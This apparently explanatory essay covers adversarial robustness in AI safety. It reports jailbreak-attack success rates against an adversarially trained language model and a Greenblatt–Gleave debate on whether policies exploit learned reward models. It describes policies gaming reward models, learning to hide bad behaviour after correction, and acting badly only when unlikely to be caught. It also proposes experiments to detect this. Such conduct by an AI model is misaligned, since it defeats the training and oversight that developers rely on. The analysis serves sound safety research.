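Adversarial training has also made language models much harder to attack. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model together with an attacker that adapts to it. The researchers then ran three established attack methods directly on the finished model, each searching for prompts that would make the model comply with harmful requests. The success rates fell from 45% to 7%, from 49% to 10% and from 62% to 25%. The defence focused mainly on readable prompts, which the first two methods write.

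These are large improvements in bounded robustness, but they are less reassuring against an attacker who needs only one success. If an attack works on 7.2% of requests and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries 50 requests will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The defended system here is the language model itself, not a separate scorer, but the same calculation applies to a text filter.

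### Greenblatt and Gleave on reward models

In 2023, two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, discussed whether reward models need this kind of robustness. The discussion began with a FAR.AI essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay argued that plans to use one AI system to train or check another will fail if the second system can exploit the first, and it rated this risk as high for learned reward models. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they never would. They continued the discussion after Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) described the Go attacks in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

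Greenblatt argued that a regularly updated reward model never has to withstand unlimited search. If the policy finds an exploit, the resulting outputs will appear among those that people judge, and their judgements will correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate enough about the current policy's outputs for the next stretch of training, and each update allows a little more optimisation. On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit needs more labels, so robustness is a question of sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each label.

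He was optimistic about sample efficiency because reinforcement learning from human feedback already worked well commercially, and he believed larger models needed fewer labels. He also thought failures caused by the reward model alone would mostly be harmless, because they would make the policy less useful, so developers would notice them early and have a commercial reason to fix them. His argument requires that the policy cannot fool the people who judge its outputs, but he considered that a separate problem.

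Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary reward-model training. He wrote that, at worst, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He expected the retraining loop to work with enough human data and some tuning. He also agreed that the policy's quality is what matters in the end, since developers can discard the reward model after training.

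His main reservation was that the number of labels might be enormous. If each correction carries over to many related exploits, the number might grow in proportion to the task's difficulty. If most exploits need their own correction, it might grow exponentially, and developers might as well train the policy directly on human judgements. Gleave pointed out that explicit adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and saw no reason the adversarial training implicit in the loop should do better.

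He was particularly worried about tasks that people cannot do well themselves. When a pretrained model already has the relevant ability, a little feedback may be enough to bring it out. Teaching a model a new ability could take much more reinforcement learning, and the policy might exploit the reward model before people could supply enough new judgements. Greenblatt doubted that such training would be necessary, because a model that predicts human writing well enough may already have abilities beyond those of the writers. Gleave also thought that people may be unable to judge the outputs of very capable systems at all. Developers would then need other AI systems to help judge them, and the policy might exploit those systems too.

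Gleave also suggested that a temporary error could do lasting damage. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might remove that behaviour or only teach the policy to hide it. Greenblatt saw little reason to expect this. Gleave called it his central concern in the first discussion but said in the second that his view did not depend on it.

They also discussed direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Greenblatt suggested this should entirely resolve the concern for ordinary training, but Gleave suspected it would only make the problem implicit. Later work found that the reward models implied by this method are less accurate on unfamiliar data, which gives his suspicion some support.

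The Go results undermine the hope that correcting one exploit will automatically correct similar ones, which affects how many labels a loop needs. They don't refute Greenblatt's argument, because the final attackers trained against defenders that no longer changed. Asghari and colleagues' results support it, since their loop needed far fewer comparisons than training on a fixed dataset. But their judge was correct by construction, so the experiment didn't test the cases that worried Gleave most.

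Greenblatt's argument also does not extend to safety filters. He noted that an always-correct scorer would be valuable for blocking rare but very harmful outputs. Correcting a filter after the first successful attack may be too late.

### Observations that would decide between them

The most direct test would measure how many new labels it takes to keep a reward model's average error below a fixed level as the policy moves further from its starting point. If Greenblatt is right, that number will grow slowly and larger models will need fewer labels. Gleave's concern would be justified if the number grew steeply, especially on tasks the starting model could not already do.

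The injury classifier shows how much depends on the shape of this curve. Redwood used about 19,000 adversarial passages to double the time an attack took, to 26 minutes. Raising it to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would require roughly twelve more doublings. A single doubling isn't enough to tell how many passages that would take. The total would be about 230,000 if each doubling took as many as the first, but more than 150 million if each took twice as many as the one before.

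Gleave proposed another test, in which developers would train a policy for a short time, have people judge its outputs, and update the reward model. They would then restore the policy to its state before that training and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, until people approved of the result. This should largely prevent the policy from ever benefiting from an exploit. Developers could count the extra labels to measure how much more labelling the reward model's weaknesses make necessary.

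The same test could show whether temporary errors do lasting harm. Researchers could compare policies restarted after each exploit with policies that continued training, and look for bad behaviour that appears only when the policy is unlikely to be caught. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies did much worse than their restarted ones, so a policy's history can matter, but their experiment was not designed to detect concealment.

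The experiments should include tasks where the researchers know the right answers but the judges do not, to test whether failures would be as visible as Greenblatt expects. If the judges' approval kept rising while accuracy fell, developers would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.
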